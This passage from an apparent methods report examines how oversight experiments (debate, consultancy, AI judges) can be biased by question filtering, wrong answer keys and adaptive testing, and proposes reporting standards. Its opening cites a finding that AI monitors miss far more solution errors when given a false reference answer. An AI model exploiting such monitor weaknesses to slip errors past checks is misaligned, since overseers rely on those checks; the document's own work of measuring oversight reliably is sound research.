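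Monitors also missed more errors when the false reference answer matched a solution's wrong conclusion. They flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they saw the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they saw no answer. Yeadon and colleagues had corrected the keys for 14 of the 79 questions they used. With the original keys, the monitors would have received false reference answers on 18% of the questions.

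### Why checking only the failures is unfair

An experimenter can correct wrong answer keys by rechecking the key whenever a model or judge fails. However, rechecking only a favoured model's failures will inflate that model's score.

Suppose a test has 900 sound questions and 100 ambiguous ones. Each ambiguous question has two equally defensible answers, but the key lists only one. Models A and B each get 810 of the sound questions right and match the key on 50 of the ambiguous ones by luck. The experimenter reviews Model A's 140 failures and removes the 50 ambiguous questions among them from the test.

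| Questions checked | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Only those Model A failed | 90.5% | 87.9% |
| All | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The review removes the ambiguous questions on which Model A's answer happened to differ from the key and keeps the 50 on which it happened to match. Model B had matched the key on about half of the removed questions, so it loses those points. If the experimenter instead gives Model A credit for its defensible answers and doesn't rescore Model B, the gap grows to five points.

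The same thing happens in an oversight experiment if A is judges who saw a debate and B is judges who didn't. A researcher who reads only the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, and drops the questions that turn out to have bad keys, will make debate look more helpful.

Checking every question that any of several models failed is fairer, but it still misses bad questions that they all passed. Vendrow and colleagues checked this way and therefore call their error counts a lower bound. On four of their benchmarks, including SVAMP, the share of bad questions was larger than the error rates reported for leading models, so models must have been marked correct on some bad questions. Yuan and colleagues also chose questions for review by looking for failures, disagreements and scoring problems. They did not review 3,354 of the 8,831 questions, or any of those they had removed as too easy.

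What reviewers know about the model can also influence them. The clinicians who reviewed the medical dataset could see GPT-4's answers but not the key. One clinician agreed with GPT-4 on 69.1% of the first 149 questions and with the key on 45.6%. Recchia and colleagues then told the clinicians that, according to the key, GPT-4 was right on only 20% of the questions. Of the remaining 170, this clinician agreed with GPT-4 on 57.6% and with the key on the same percentage. The other clinicians' agreement rates hardly changed. Reviewers should therefore answer a question themselves before they see the model's answer, and should not know which model or protocol passed it.

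Experimenters who can't check every question can check all the failures and a random sample of the passes. In the example, a sample of 100 of Model A's 860 passes would contain about six ambiguous questions, enough to show that 90.5% is too high. The sample has to be reasonably large, because up to about 3% of the passes could still be faulty even if reviewers find nothing wrong in a sample of 100.

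## Adaptive testing and weighting as ways to select without bias

Choosing questions by difficulty doesn't have to distort a result. Computerised adaptive tests, which many schools and employers use, choose each question based on its difficulty and the test taker's earlier answers, yet still give comparable scores to people who answered different questions. Survey researchers sample some groups more heavily than others, then use weights to correct for the imbalance.

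Both methods use information that experiments with filtered questions usually throw away. Adaptive testing uses all the answers that guided the selection, and weighting uses each question's chance of being selected.

### How an adaptive test works

Adaptive tests rely on item response theory, which Land and Bikel used to find wrong answer keys. In the two-parameter model, the chance that a test taker gets a question right is

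P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability, and *b* is the question's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination, *a*, measures how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. For example, someone with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and an 88% chance if the discrimination is 2. Before the test, someone has to estimate *a* and *b* for every question from many other test takers' answers, which is called calibration.

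The model also shows how much each question would reveal about a test taker's ability:

information = a²P(1 − P)

The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information from the questions answered. The best questions have high discrimination and a probability P of a correct answer equal to 50%, the value at which P(1 − P) is largest.

Suppose a judge's answers so far suggest an ability of 0, with a standard error of 0.50, and three questions remain:

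| Question | Discrimination | Difficulty | Chance of a right answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.2 | 43% | 0.55 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5% | 0.10 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.0 | 50% | 0.06 |

The algorithm picks Question A, scores the judge's answer and updates the estimate. A right answer raises the estimated ability to about 0.19, and a wrong one lowers it to about −0.14. Either way, the standard error falls to about 0.47. The algorithm then recalculates the information for the remaining questions and picks another, repeating these steps until the standard error is small enough or the test reaches a fixed length.

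Because the algorithm keeps selecting questions that a judge has about an even chance of answering correctly, every judge's raw accuracy drifts towards 50%. On a fixed test of questions with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, a judge with ability −1 would score 27% and a judge with ability 1 would score 73%. On an adaptive test, both would score about 50%, but the second judge would be answering much harder questions. The ability estimate accounts for this because it is roughly the ability at which the model would predict the judge's actual results on those questions. A judge who gets half the questions right at difficulty 1 therefore has an estimated ability of about 1.

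In an adaptive test, judges who did better with a protocol would get harder questions and still score about 50%, so an experimenter who compared raw accuracy could miss the protocol's benefit entirely.

Guessing changes the target. For multiple-choice questions, a three-parameter model adds a minimum chance of success, *c*:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If *c* is 0.5, as for pure guessing between two options, the most informative question is one the judge has an 81% chance of getting right, so the judge's accuracy in an adaptive test drifts towards 81%. That question provides only about 36% as much information as the best question with the same discrimination and no guessing, so the test would need to be nearly three times as long for the same precision.

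### When an experimenter can ignore selection

The full record of an adaptive test consists of the questions picked and the answers given. Its probability is a product of two factors for each round:

(chance of picking this question, given the earlier answers) × (chance of this answer, given the question and θ)

The first factor depends only on the algorithm and the earlier answers, not on the judge's ability, so it cancels out when we compare how well different abilities explain the record. The estimate is therefore the same as if the experimenter had fixed the questions in advance. In 1976, Donald Rubin set out the general principle that an analyst who works from the likelihood can ignore how the data were selected if the selection depended only on data that remain in the analysis.

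The principle no longer applies if the experimenter discards the answers that determined the selection. Suppose a judge with ability 0 tries 100 questions with difficulty −1 and 100 with difficulty 1, all with discrimination 1. The judge will fail about 27 of the easier questions and 73 of the harder ones, and a filter that selects failed questions will keep only those 100 or so.

| Answers in the analysis | Accuracy | Estimated ability |
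|---|---|---|
| All 200 original answers | 50% | 0 |
| Only the 100 failures | 0% | As low as the scale goes |
| New unaided answers to the 100 failed questions | 39% | 0 |

The last row gives the right ability because the experimenter already knows how difficult the questions are. A judge with ability 0 should get 39% on that mix of easier and harder questions. But this works only if the listed difficulties explain everything except luck. If the judge also has particular gaps in knowledge, the filter will have favored questions that fall in those gaps, and the estimated ability will be too low.

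Filtered oversight experiments usually fall well short of Rubin's condition. They omit the answers to the rejected questions from the analysis and rarely have calibrated difficulties that could link the remaining questions to the pool. Most importantly, judges never answer the rejected questions with the protocol's help.

Keeping the filter answers would solve only part of the problem. In the Beta(2,2) pool described earlier, the judge failed half the questions on the first run and got 40% of those right on the second. The experimenter can work out from these two results that the judge would get 60% on a second run of the questions it passed, and 50% on the whole pool.

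Suppose the protocol raises accuracy on the failed questions from 40% to 50%. If it lowers accuracy on the passed questions from 60% to 50%, its effect on the whole pool is zero. If it instead raises accuracy on those questions from 60% to 75%, its effect is 12.5 points. The filtered experiment would produce the same data in both cases.

Jain and colleagues came closer than most to meeting the condition, because they had the AI's confidence and unaided human answers for every sentence. But they compared forms of assistance only on the low-confidence sentences, so their comparison can't show which form would work best on the rest.

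### Drawing questions with known probabilities

Weighting solves this problem if the experimenter tests the protocol on at least some of the questions that a filter would have rejected. Each question gets a known chance of entering the experiment, and each result counts in inverse proportion to that chance. A question with a one-in-ten chance therefore stands for ten questions. If yᵢ is the result on question *i*, πᵢ is its chance of selection and *N* is the size of the pool, then

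estimated average for the pool = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

where the sum covers only the questions drawn.

In the pool described earlier, the protocol helps a little on the easy half of the questions and much more on the hard half, for an average effect of 8 points. The experimenter randomly draws a tenth of the easy questions and nine-tenths of the hard ones.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
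| In the pool | 500 | 500 |
| Drawn | 50 | 450 |
| Protocol effect | 1 point | 15 points |
| Weight of each question | 10 | 1.11 |
| Questions represented | 500 | 500 |

The unweighted average effect is 13.6 points, the same as with the filter. Weighting lowers it to 8 points, the true average for the pool.

The experimenter needs to know the exact probability of selecting each question but doesn't need an accurate measure of difficulty. In the Beta(2,2) pool, the experimenter could keep all the questions the judge failed and a random fifth of those it passed. In a new unaided run, the judge would average 43% on the selected questions without weights and 50% with them. Regression to the mean doesn't bias the weighted average, because the weights depend only on how the experimenter drew the questions.

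Weighting usually makes the estimate noisier. If the judge answers each of the 500 questions in the table once with the protocol and once without, the weighted effect has a standard error of about 2.6 points, compared with 2.3 for 500 questions split evenly between easy and hard. Matching the even split's precision would take about 26% more questions.

Drawing questions with unequal probabilities can also reduce the standard error. Results vary more on the hard questions, so drawing about 150 easy and 350 hard questions would lower it to 2.2 points. The draw in the table includes only 50 easy questions, which is too few because each then has a weight of 10.

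A common rule of thumb for the cost of uneven weights is

effective number of questions = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the draw in the table, this gives 180 instead of 500. It exaggerates the loss here because it assumes that results vary equally on all questions, but they vary less on the easy ones. Very small selection probabilities can still be a serious problem. If a question in a pool of 1,000 has a 1% chance of selection, it gets a weight of 100, and a single lucky answer can raise the estimated accuracy by ten percentage points.

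Active testing, which Jannik Kossen and colleagues proposed in 2021, applies weighting when checking answers takes a lot of time or money. Another model predicts which questions the tested model is likely to get wrong, and the experimenter draws those questions more often, checks the answers and weights the results. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, as long as every question has some chance of selection. An ordinary filter gives rejected questions no chance of selection, so weighting can't correct for their absence.

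### Adaptive tests of language models

Researchers have recently begun to test language models adaptively, mainly to save money. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) calibrated six benchmarks with the results of 102 models. It then tested six other models at many points during training, using the two-parameter model and always picking the most informative question.

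To check whether the scores measured a real skill, a model's result on one benchmark was used to predict its rank on a related one. With ten questions per benchmark, the average error was 20.0 places for accuracy on random questions, 14.1 for ability estimated from random questions, and 10.1 for the full adaptive method. More than half of the improvement therefore came from using ability instead of accuracy. With 500 questions, the errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3 places, so adaptive selection added almost nothing to the predictions. It still cut the measured variation in scores from one point in training to the next by about half.

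Adaptive selection also avoids many questions with wrong answer keys. Stronger models do not reliably do better on these questions, so their estimated discrimination tends to be low and the method is less likely to choose them. In tests of 100 questions from MMLU, adaptive selection chose an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.75 for random selection.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced ATLAS, a system that uses the three-parameter model and calibration data from more than 3,000 models. It picks each question at random from the five most informative, uses at least 30 questions, and stops when the standard error falls below a chosen threshold or after 500 questions.

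On the benchmark HellaSwag, ATLAS needed an average of 41 of the 5,600 questions. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the full set by an average of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random questions. The advantage was smaller when the researchers converted ability back into accuracy, with ATLAS off by 2.0 percentage points and the random sample by 2.4. On TruthfulQA, 100 random questions estimated accuracy slightly better than ATLAS did with 48 (2.1 points off against 2.3). ATLAS needs fewer questions, but an experimenter who only wants to know a pool's average accuracy may do nearly as well with a somewhat larger random sample.

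*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested the method from Hofmann and colleagues on six safety benchmarks. It measured how closely the ranking of ten new models on a few questions matched their ranking on the full benchmark. On AIR-Bench 2024, six of the 5,694 questions (0.1%) were enough for a rank correlation of 0.91. On four of the other five benchmarks, the method reached 0.90 with between 4% and 20% of the questions, but on HarmBench, one of the four, random selection did just as well.

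The exception was SafetyBench, which has 11,435 questions. Random selection reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 questions, while adaptive selection reached only 0.82 after 3,000. Adaptive selection was better for very short tests, but the questions it tended to select did not represent the whole benchmark well.

Rankings are also easier to reproduce than the size of a difference. Six questions may be enough to put ten models in nearly the right order, but they are too few to tell whether a protocol adds five percentage points or ten.

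*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) introduces Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which looks for questions that a model passes about half the time. Wang, Yu and Zhang ran each question 40 times on each of nine reference models, and kept it if at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time. Forty runs give a far less noisy estimate of the pass rate than the single run used in many filters. The tests covered refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following complicated instructions, and resisting pressure to change a correct answer.

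The resulting scale depended little on any one reference model. Leaving out each model in turn changed that model's estimated ability by at most 0.08. The method was less reliable for new models. When a new model's ability was within the range of the reference models, estimates from a short adaptive test differed from those from the full set of questions by an average of 0.13 to 0.24, depending on the type of test. Outside that range, the average difference was as high as 0.74.

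If a new model falls outside the range, the system creates more questions near the model's 50% point and runs them on the reference models to put the new questions on the same scale. For Falcon-H1R-7B, the short test of refusing harmful requests had given an ability estimate of 4.91. With the new questions, the estimates were between 3.12 and 3.28.

Hofmann and colleagues describe a similar limit. Questions that none of the calibration models can answer cannot be ranked by difficulty. ATLAS also became less accurate when Li, Tang and colleagues calibrated it on models released before May 2024 and tested it on later ones. With the strictest stopping rule, the average error in its ability estimates was 0.126, compared with 0.084 for a random mix of models. Experiments on frontier models would therefore need frequent recalibration.

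### Lucky estimates of question quality

Adaptive tests have their own selection bias, which comes from the calibration. The algorithm tends to select questions with high estimated discrimination and treats the estimates as exact, but some are high only by luck. Because information depends on the square of discrimination, a 10% overestimate of discrimination inflates the information by 21%.

Psychometricians call this capitalisation on chance. Van der Linden and Glas explain in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing* that it can happen whenever someone selects the best items from a larger set using noisy estimates.

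Veldkamp and Verschoor (2019), in *Robust Computerized Adaptive Testing*, illustrate the problem with 100 simulated questions that are equally good and whose estimated parameters differ only because of small calibration errors. If a test builder picks the ten that look most informative, the test appears to provide 20% more information than it does.

Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, measured the effect in simulations modelled on a real English grammar test. They created sets of 197 and 788 questions, calibrated them on simulated test takers, and gave 20-question adaptive tests. With 1,000 people in the calibration, estimates of the tests' information were 12% to 24% too high for people of medium to high ability. With 500 people, they were about 30% too high, and nearly 40% in the worst case. With the larger set and 500 people, more than 90% of the questions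 chosen at some ability levels had overestimated discrimination. Tests with randomly chosen questions had much less of this problem.

The ability estimates remained nearly unbiased, but their reported precision was too high, because overstating the information by 30% makes the standard error about 12% too small. An adaptive test may then stop too early, or a difference between two judges may look more certain than it is.

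Larger calibration samples reduce the problem, while larger question sets make it worse because they contain more lucky estimates to choose from. In an earlier simulation by van der Linden and Glas, questions calibrated on small samples were selected more often than others.

Another remedy is to calibrate the questions twice, using one set of estimates to select questions and the other to score the answers. Chance errors in the first set then don't carry over to the second. Olea and colleagues tried two changes to the selection rule. Choosing questions by difficulty alone nearly eliminated the bias but made the ability estimates less accurate. Starting with nearly random questions and gradually giving more weight to information reduced the bias without losing accuracy. Veldkamp and Verschoor subtracted an allowance for error from the most promising questions, but this had less effect than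 they expected.

ATLAS may also overstate its precision. With the stopping threshold set at a standard error of 0.1, normally distributed errors would average about 0.08 in size. The actual average was 0.064 on TruthfulQA, but 0.157 on HellaSwag and 0.155 on WinoGrande. Overestimated discrimination could explain part of the excess, but so could a statistical model that fits the answers poorly. ATLAS was calibrated on thousands of language models, which makes large chance errors in the discrimination estimates less likely.

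Calibration error is a more plausible explanation for the poor result on SafetyBench. Spagliardi and colleagues had results from only 29 models and held out ten for testing, which left 19 to calibrate 11,435 questions. They did not test this explanation, though, and adaptive selection worked better on another benchmark with equally few models.

A similar winner's curse affects experimenters who try several prompts and report the best score, and it could affect a researcher who tried ten ways of instructing debaters. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction called SIREN. It repeatedly splits the test questions in half, uses one half to set weights for the candidate prompts, and scores the weighted combination on the other half. The bootstrap, a method of simulating repeated samples, then gives a margin of error that accounts for the selection.

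On mathematics and law questions, the best prompt's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above the reference value, while SIREN's estimates were within 0.2 points of it. But the reference value was the expected score of SIREN's weighted combination of prompts. With the experiment's settings, prompts with similar scores got nearly equal weights, so the best prompt scored above the reference value partly because it really was better than the others.

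Another method in the study measured the bias more clearly by picking the best prompt on one half of the questions, scoring it on the other half, and averaging over repeated splits. The usual method gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points higher. Most of that difference is probably luck in the winning score, although choosing with half as many questions may also produce slightly worse prompts. SIREN corrects only for the choice of prompts, so it would not remove the bias caused by a filter that had already selected the questions.

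### Do the difficulties still hold when the judge has help?

An adaptive oversight experiment would measure a judge's ability with and without the protocol, and treat the difference as the protocol effect. This assumes the protocol helps the judge in the same way on every question, as if the judge had become more capable. But a protocol may help much more on some questions than on others, in which case difficulties measured without the protocol no longer apply when the judge uses it.

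Suppose half the questions in a pool can be settled with a quotation and half require difficult reasoning. All have difficulty 0 and discrimination close to 1, so an unaided judge with ability 0 gets 50% on both kinds. A debate raises accuracy to 88% on the quotation questions and doesn't help with the reasoning questions, so the true protocol effect across the pool is 19 points. If the reasoning questions have slightly higher estimated discrimination, the algorithm might choose four of them for every quotation question. With the debate, the judge would then score about 58% on the chosen questions, and the experimenter would estimate a gain of about 8 points.

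Real protocols vary in this way. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate helped mainly when the judge could not read the article. An item response model that gives each question a single difficulty can't represent that pattern.

Even without a protocol, difficulty can differ between models in ways that a single scale misses. For each reference model, Wang and colleagues searched for harmful requests that the model would refuse about half the time. The shared scale predicted that one of the models would refuse the requests found for it 83% of the time. Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that difficulty and discrimination describe how a particular group of models responds to a question, and are not fixed properties of the question.

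In educational testing, a question shows differential item functioning if it is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. An experimenter can check for this by giving the same random sample of questions to judges with and without the protocol, and calibrating the questions separately for each condition. If the protocol makes all the questions easier by about the same amount on the ability scale, the original difficulties are still usable. If some questions become much easier and others don't, a single ability score will hide the protocol's uneven effect.

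That check needs a lot of data. Olea and colleagues did not consider 500 test takers an unusually small calibration sample, but the debate experiments with human judges on QuALITY had only about 20 participants each. Model judges are easier to find in large numbers, but the experimenter would have to run the protocol with each one.

Weighting is safer when experimenters can't calibrate the questions well, because it doesn't assume that difficulties stay the same. Experimenters can still use unaided difficulty to decide which questions to draw more often. If the protocol changes which questions are hard, the sampling probabilities may no longer be the most efficient, but the weighted estimate of the protocol's effect will still be unbiased.

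## What an oversight experiment should report about its questions

Readers can correct for an experimenter's choice of questions only if they know how the experimenter made it. Medical researchers have the same problem with diagnostic tests, because a test's measured accuracy depends on which patients take it. They have spent decades measuring this effect and writing guidelines on what a study should report, and much of that work applies to oversight experiments.

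### Spectrum bias in medicine

In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a diagnostic test can look more accurate than it is if researchers try it on too narrow a range of people. Their two examples, a blood test for cancer (carcinoembryonic antigen) and a dye test for bacterial infection (nitro-blue tetrazolium), had both seemed promising at first but later proved disappointing.

The problem, known as spectrum bias, often arises when researchers compare obviously ill patients with healthy volunteers. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, call these groups "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". Such a study leaves out the mild and ambiguous cases, which are the hardest to diagnose.

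Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, illustrate the effect with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and the test is right for 97% of each group. In another study, of the general population, the test detects 72% of infections and clears 92% of uninfected people. If 10% of a doctor's patients have an infection, the clinic study's figures imply that a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected, while the population study's figures imply a 50% chance.

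A medical test's sensitivity is the share of ill people it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. In an oversight experiment, these correspond to the share of wrong answers a judge rejects and the share of right answers the judge accepts. Neither changes just because illness becomes more common, but both can change if the ill people are more severely ill or the healthy people have fewer symptoms that resemble the illness.

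Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, measured the effect of such choices in 184 studies of 218 tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines both kinds of accuracy:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

According to Pavlou and colleagues, the diagnostic odds ratio was 3.0 times as high in studies that recruited ill and healthy people separately (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). For a test with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80%, that increase would make both appear to be 87%. A later review estimated a factor of 4.9, but only five of its studies used this design, so the interval is wide (0.6 to 37). *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) also reports consistent evidence that separate recruitment and disease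 severity both affect measured accuracy.

The effect can be smaller, or even reversed. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* covers AI systems that detect dead bone tissue in the hip. Eight studies with healthy controls had a combined odds ratio of 111, while four studies whose controls had other diseases had a ratio of 423. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, leaving out the four studies with separately recruited controls made little difference to the result. The studies being compared may also have differed in other ways, but these results show that readers can't correct a suspicious result just by dividing it by three.

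Oversight experiments usually favor hard cases over clear-cut ones, and this bias can make a protocol look better or worse than it is. As in medicine, results from selected cases may not apply to the rest.

### What STARD and CONSORT cover

STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) is a checklist for studies of medical tests. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists the current 30 items. Authors should state who was eligible, how they found participants (for example, through earlier test results), and whether they took a random sample, everyone who came in during a period, or whoever was convenient. They should also include a diagram showing how many people remained at each step, describe how severe the disease was, count the test results separately for people with and without the disease, and give confidence intervals.

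CONSORT does the same job for randomised trials. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents the latest version, which also has 30 items and a diagram. The items cover where to find the trial's registration and written plan, which participants each analysis includes, and any important changes after the trial began.

Both guidelines are relevant because an experiment that randomly assigns judges to debate or consultancy is a randomised trial, and one that measures how well judges catch a model's mistakes resembles a study of a diagnostic test.

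A checklist doesn't guarantee good reporting. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 studies of emergency ultrasound reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 radiology papers and found that fewer than 20% explained their sample size or gave separate counts for people with and without the disease. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review in which 25 of 27 items were more complete in journals that endorsed the CONSORT guideline, though those journals may have been more careful to begin with.

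### Nine items for oversight experiments

The following list is a proposal, not an established standard. The right-hand column shows which parts have a counterpart in STARD or CONSORT and which are new.

| What to report | Counterpart in existing guidelines |
|---|---|
| Number of questions before and after each filtering step | Flow diagram (both) |
| Who or what gave the filter readings, how many there were, and whether any were reused | How researchers found participants (STARD); number and reuse of readings are new |
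| A fresh baseline | None |
| Results on a random sample of the unfiltered pool | Type of sample (STARD); requiring a random one is new |
| Separate accuracy on the overseen model's right and wrong answers | Separate counts for people with and without the disease (STARD) |
| Scores of deference, following the stronger model and a coin toss | None |
| A check of the answer key on both failed and passed questions | Description of how researchers established the true diagnosis (STARD); the check is new |
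| Uncertainty over questions as well as judges | Confidence intervals (STARD); covering both is new |
| A filter fixed in advance, with any changes explained | Registration and written plan (both); changes (CONSORT) |

Readers need to know the number of questions in the original pool to tell how common the selected questions are. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* describes the same problem in medicine. If researchers sample ill and healthy people from a population of unknown size, they can't calculate how likely someone who tests positive is to be ill. Similarly, a 13-point gain on questions where two models disagree could mean a gain of one point or ten on the whole pool.

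The counts should also include runs that failed for technical reasons. In one comparison by Jiang and colleagues, six of 72 debates and one of 72 disagreement resolutions did not finish. Among the completed runs, accuracy was 41.7% for debate and 66.2% for disagreement resolution. Because they published the number of failures, readers can work out the worst case for their conclusion. If all six missing debates had ended in the right answer and the missing disagreement resolution in a wrong one, disagreement resolution would still have been more accurate, by 18.8 points instead of 24.5.

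A paper should report the number of filter readings, because a question labeled "hard" after one failure is more likely to have been selected by luck than one labeled "hard" after ten. It should also report whether any of these readings are included in the results, as they are in the experts' accuracies that Jiang and colleagues report.

A new baseline, measured after the questions are selected, keeps regression to the mean out of the measured effect. The unaided judges should come from the same group as the judges who use the protocol, and both should choose from the same answers.

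Of the items an experiment should report, only the results on a random sample of the unfiltered pool show how the protocol affects questions that the filter rejects. The sample can be small, and it can be drawn in two parts, one from the questions that pass the filter and one from the rest.

A paper should report the judge's accuracy separately for right and wrong model answers, so that readers can estimate the overall score for any share of wrong answers. It should also give the number of judgments behind each accuracy figure, since there are often fewer wrong answers. When two experts disagree, the paper should report the judge's accuracy when the stronger expert is right and when the stronger expert is wrong.

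The three simple scores show how much of a result a judge could get without weighing arguments. When the judge sees one model's answer, the natural comparison is deference. When the judge sees two models' answers, the comparisons are a coin toss and always following the stronger model. Experimenters should use separate questions to determine which model is stronger, because otherwise one may appear stronger by luck.

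Checking the answer key only on failed questions resembles what medical researchers call verification bias. Doctors may be more likely to order a definitive test for patients whose first test looked abnormal, so patients whose disease the first test missed rarely enter the study. Pavlou and colleagues cite a study in which heart scans appeared to have a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 13%. Correcting for who had received the definitive test changed those figures to 65% and 67%.

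The reported uncertainty has to account for variation among questions as well as judges, because a new experiment would use different questions. If 500 people judge the same ten debates, the experimenter will know precisely how well people judge those ten, but not how well they would judge other debates.

An experimenter who can choose the filter after seeing the results can choose the one that makes the protocol look best. Suppose a protocol has no effect, and someone tests it on ten non-overlapping sets of questions, each chosen by a different filter. The chance that at least one set shows a significant effect at the usual 5% level is about 40%. The sets chosen by real filters overlap, which lowers the chance but doesn't remove the problem. A plan written before the results are seen should therefore name the filter, its threshold and the versions of any models it relies on.

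### A worked plan

Suppose a judge answers 1,000 questions alone and gets 300 wrong. The experimenter then randomly draws 150 of those 300 and 50 of the other 700. On each of these 200 questions, one new judge from the same group answers alone and another answers with the protocol.

| | Questions failed in the filter run | Questions passed in the filter run |
|---|---|---|
| In the pool | 300 | 700 |
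| In the experiment | 150 | 50 |
| Weight of each question | 2 | 14 |
| Fresh unaided accuracy | 30% | 87% |
| Accuracy with the protocol | 50% | 83% |
| Protocol effect | +20 points | −4 points |
| 95% confidence interval | +9 to +31 | −18 to +10 |

The plain average over the 200 questions is

(150 × 20 + 50 × (−4)) / 200 = +14 points

and the weighted average is

0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−4) = +3.2 points

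The +20 supports the claim that the protocol helps on questions that this kind of judge fails at a first attempt. The +3.2 is the best estimate for the whole pool. The +14 should not be the headline result, because the judge had failed three-quarters of the questions in that set, and that proportion resulted only from the experimenter's choice of sample sizes.

The weighted figure is very uncertain. The standard errors are 5.54 points for the failed questions and 7.13 for the passed ones, so for the weighted average it is

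√((0.3 × 5.54)² + (0.7 × 7.13)²) = 5.3 points

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −7 to +14 points, and the experiment can't tell whether the protocol helps or harms on the pool as a whole. About 90% of the variance comes from the 50 passed questions, because they stand for 700. (These calculations assume that a question's difficulty without the protocol is unrelated to its difficulty with it, within each group. If the two are positively related, as is likely, the intervals will be somewhat narrower.)

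If the experimenter mainly wants an estimate for the whole pool, they should replace some of the failed questions with passed ones. Using 75 failed questions and 125 passed ones lowers the standard error of the weighted average from 5.3 points to 3.9, but makes the estimate for the failed questions less precise.

Recruiting more judges for the same 50 passed questions reduces the standard error less than it may seem to. Suppose ten judges answer each question with the protocol and ten without it, and the true effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points. An experimenter who treats these as 500 independent comparisons will report a standard error of 2.3 points. The correct standard error is 3.5 points, and adding judges could not bring it below 2.8.

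In the example, using a fresh baseline changes the plain average but has little effect on the weighted one. Compared with the filter run, the protocol would seem to add 50 points on the failed questions and take away 17 on the passed ones. The plain average would be +33 instead of +14. The weighted average would still be about +3.2, because the judge's bad luck on the failed questions and good luck on the passed ones cancel out over the whole pool. They can't cancel out in a study that samples only failed questions.

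### Three published experiments

The table applies five of the nine items to three studies: the first study by Recchia and colleagues, which fixed the error share; the experiment by Jiang and colleagues on model disagreements; and the debates by Michael and colleagues about stories that people found hard.

| Item | Recchia and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
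| Source of the filter readings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unaided accuracy measured outside the filter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random sample of the unfiltered pool | No | No | No |
| Separate accuracy on right and wrong answers | Yes | No | For consultancy |
| Score from deference or following the stronger model | Yes | Yes | 50% by design |

All three have a usable baseline, so regression to the mean in the judges' scores does not explain their results. But because they lack a random sample of the unfiltered pool, their results don't show how much each protocol would help on unfiltered questions.

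Jiang and colleagues give the number of questions they kept from each benchmark but not the number they started with. That leaves out the share of questions on which the experts disagreed, which readers need to estimate the effect on a whole benchmark. They also don't mention checking the answer keys. They mark the comparisons in which the 95% confidence interval excludes zero, but don't print the intervals or give one for the overall 12.9-point lead over debate. But they do report their settings in detail, and they reran the comparison with each expert right about half the time, which goes beyond the list.

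Michael and colleagues have the best check of the answer key, because their debaters commented on the key after every session, whether or not the judge was right.

### Existing proposals for AI evaluations

Several researchers have proposed better reporting for AI evaluations in general. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting each headline score with the exact list of test questions, the prompt wordings used, a measure of how much rewording changes the results, and a breakdown of the types of failure.

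This finding comes from tests of three models that call software tools in response to a request. Each model attempted the same 150 tasks ten times at temperature 0, then five times with each of four harmless changes to the prompt. Across the ten identical runs, between 0.7% and 2.7% of tasks had a mix of right and wrong results. Rewording the prompt appeared to matter far more, with a spread 11 to 58 times as large.

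However, that ratio compares two different quantities. The spread for identical runs is the variation in a model's average score over 150 tasks, while the spread for rewording is the variation in results on single tasks, which is naturally much larger. For example, the larger Llama model had exactly the same accuracy with two wordings, and its results differed in only two of 750 matched attempts, yet the reported spread is 5.2 points.

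An appendix gives the single-task figures for identical runs too, which allow a fairer comparison:

| Model | Spread between identical runs | Typical spread between wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11 points | 19 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | about 10 points | 10 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 to 5 points | 16 points |

On this basis, rewording mattered about four times as much as rerunning for the smallest model, less than twice as much for Gemini, and no more for the larger Llama. The effect of rewording is still worth reporting, especially when the judge is a small model, but it needs to be reported on the same scale as the other sources of error.

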